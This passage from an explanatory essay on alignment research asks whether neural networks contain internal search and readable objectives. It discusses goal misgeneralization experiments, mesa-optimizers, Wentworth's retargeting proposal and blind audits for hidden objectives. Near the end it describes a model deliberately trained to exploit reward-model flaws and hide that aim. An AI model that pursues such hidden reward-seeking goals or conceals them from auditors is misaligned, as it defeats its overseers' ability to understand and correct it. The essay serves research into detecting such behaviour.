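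One of the Sokoban researchers had concluded that DT-Net, the maze solver that fills in dead ends, is technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two points in a maze without loops. But it can't pursue any other kind of goal, so the researcher thought studying it would teach us little about more capable optimizers.

### Wrong goals without search

Agents can pursue the wrong goal competently without doing any search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that stayed competent in new settings but pursued something other than what training had rewarded. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right end.

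In another game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys were worthless, and fetching them delayed the rewards. In a third test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

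A habit of heading for the nearest key would be enough to explain the result with the chests. Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure, which they call *goal misgeneralization*, entirely by behaviour. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting and, on average, its paths τ satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side of the condition is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the path's probability under a range of programs that aren't optimizing anything. An agent can meet this condition whether it plans or follows habits, so a detector for value iteration could find nothing in an agent that behaves exactly like a planner with the wrong goal.

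More varied training helped, and it didn't require knowing how the agents worked. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (Demski, 2021) uses *mesa-searcher* for a system that searches internally, and *mesa-controller* for any system that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. Demski argues that the two are equally concerning if equally effective, because the consequences are the same. The boundary of search is also hard to draw. Demski describes a range from brute force, through methods that repeat a calculation but exploit the structure of the problem, to formulas, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Value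 iteration belongs among the methods that exploit structure.

There are still good reasons to be especially concerned about search. Demski acknowledges that a system without an explicitly represented objective may have little reason to go wrong consistently, because one bad habit doesn't make another in the same direction likely. A system that searches for ways to achieve the wrong objective, however, could find new ones in situations that training never covered. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that the ability to plan over long periods does the most to make bad outcomes likely. For these reasons, a developer could reasonably want to know whether a system searches internally, though a system that doesn't could still have harmful habits.

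### Search without dynamic programming

A system can also search without leaving anything like a Bellman backup in its weights. NicholasKees and janus note that people often search through constraints before they look for solutions. A chess player may look for threats first, since any good plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip can work out that they need a flight before settling the details of the destination. A network that searched this way would represent threats or requirements, and a detector for state values would miss them.

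*Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search broadly enough to cover every version. It lists ten possible steps, such as generating, evaluating, merging and eliminating options, which a system could combine in many ways. The post calls this definition too broad to be of any use for finding search in a network, and suggests looking for the individual steps instead. A Bellman backup combines two of these steps, evaluating and selecting, so a detector for value iteration would find only a small part of what the definition covers.

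Value iteration also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Sokoban already has too many states to fit in the agent's memory, and a system planning a company's next ten years would face far more. Such a system could still use dynamic programming over a short list of milestones, but it could equally use another method. The premise that optimization leaves this structure is therefore most plausible for small navigation agents, which can do little harm, and least plausible for systems with broad plans.

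### Reading an objective from a value map

Suppose a researcher does find value iteration, and the moves have certain outcomes. The values then reveal the rewards, because the Bellman equation also works in reverse. If the best action in state *s* leads to *s'*, its reward is

$$R = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

In the corridor, the step from C to D has a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the step from D to E has a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the agent's objective is to enter E.

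The weights may also show why E has a reward. In the maze with red doors, the researcher could trace the reward back to the picture and check whether it depends on the colour red or the shape of a door. If it depends on colour, the researcher could predict the failure with blue doors without thinking to test them. The same check might have predicted that the agent trained on yellow lines would prefer a yellow gem. For agents like these, the premise that finding the structure shows the objective holds up well.

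The discount factor also shows how far ahead the agent plans. At 0.9, a reward loses half its value in about 7 moves, and at 0.999 this takes about 693. If long-term planning is the main danger, finding a discount factor close to 1 might matter more than finding value iteration itself.

But a value function inside a network doesn't always guide its actions. Many agents have an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that, instead of learning to pursue the coin, the actor learned to move right and the critic learned to value a particular location. A researcher who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would be wrong about what the agent was doing.

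A value map over squares also reveals little about broader aims. Suppose a warehouse robot's values peak at the loading bay. The map would look the same whether the robot was delivering a parcel or stealing it. The difference lies in what set the loading bay as the destination, which could be another part of the network or an outside instruction. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, because it has to solve many different problems. Finding such a search would show where the target goes in, but any given target might be only a step towards something else. *Searching for Searching for Search* is more pessimistic and suggests that many forms of search may have no consistent overall objective.

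Finding value iteration in a robot that has to cross a building would be no cause for alarm, because the robot needs to plan its route and its developers probably wanted it to. The finding would be more worrying in a system with no obvious need to plan, such as an image classifier. Hubinger and colleagues list unintended optimization as a safety problem in its own right, alongside optimization for the wrong objective. In a system that is supposed to plan, the useful warning sign would be rewards that come from something its developers didn't expect.

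### Retargeting the search

If researchers could replace a system's objective, they wouldn't need to know what the old one was. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that they first find the AI's internal concept of something they want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. They would then find its internal search process and rewire it to aim at that concept.

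The proposal requires the AI to have a suitable concept and a search general enough to accept a new target. If both hold, retargeting would eliminate the gap between the objective the developers chose and the one the system pursues, but developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects researchers would probably have to repeat it throughout training.

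Even in a value iteration network, where the rewards are on a separate map that anyone can edit, the search may be adapted to its old target. In the corridor with a wall at C, a penalty of −1 was enough to stop the agent from planning a route through the wall to a reward of 1 at E. If a researcher replaces that reward with one of 5, a step into the wall from B is worth −1 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.05, and the agent plans a route through it. The new reward therefore has to be on the scale that the rest of the network learned to handle. Redirection can also be partial. Mini and colleagues' edits to their maze agent's goal channels sometimes failed to redirect it.

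Readers raised a similar objection to Wentworth's proposal for much larger systems. An AI can't examine every plan, so it has to use shortcuts to choose which ones to consider, and those shortcuts may suit only its original goal. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialized ways of judging whether a move will help it win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, those judgements and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

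Wentworth answered the general objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment and would work for any goal in it. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a rough guide to any destination. Another reader argued that a retargeted system might be less efficient but still good enough. The reader who had raised the Stockfish example expected the loss of efficiency to be so large that such systems couldn't compete with ones that kept their original goals.

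This disagreement depends on how much of a system's ability comes from search and how much from shortcuts, which nobody has measured in a large model. Value iteration relies very little on shortcuts, so a network that ran it cleanly would be easier to retarget than most, provided the new goal was also a set of rewards over the same states, unlike a goal such as "do what the user intends."

### Looking for hidden objectives directly

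Researchers who study language models usually look for an objective without first looking for a search algorithm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. They gave it documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit those flaws. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to avoid revealing this.

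Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams, which could inspect the model's weights and training data, found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and carefully chosen questions. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. None of the successful teams had to identify a planning algorithm.

*AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and uses an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with tools that relied only on questioning the models, although tools for examining their internals sometimes helped. Models trained on documents about their hidden behaviour were easier to investigate than models trained on demonstrations of it.

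These audits can uncover aims that a value map over squares could not express, such as pleasing a reward model. But the researchers planted the objectives, and objectives that arise by accident may be harder to recognize. The audits also rely heavily on particular prompts and examples. Reading an objective from the weights could in principle avoid that reliance, but researchers have only partly done this, and only for small networks whose tasks they already understood.

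The same kind of blind test would work for value iteration. One team could train maze agents whose rewards depended on colour, shape or location, and another could try to identify each agent's objective from its weights before seeing it act. The test should include agents that follow habits instead of searching, to check that the second team can recognize when search is absent.
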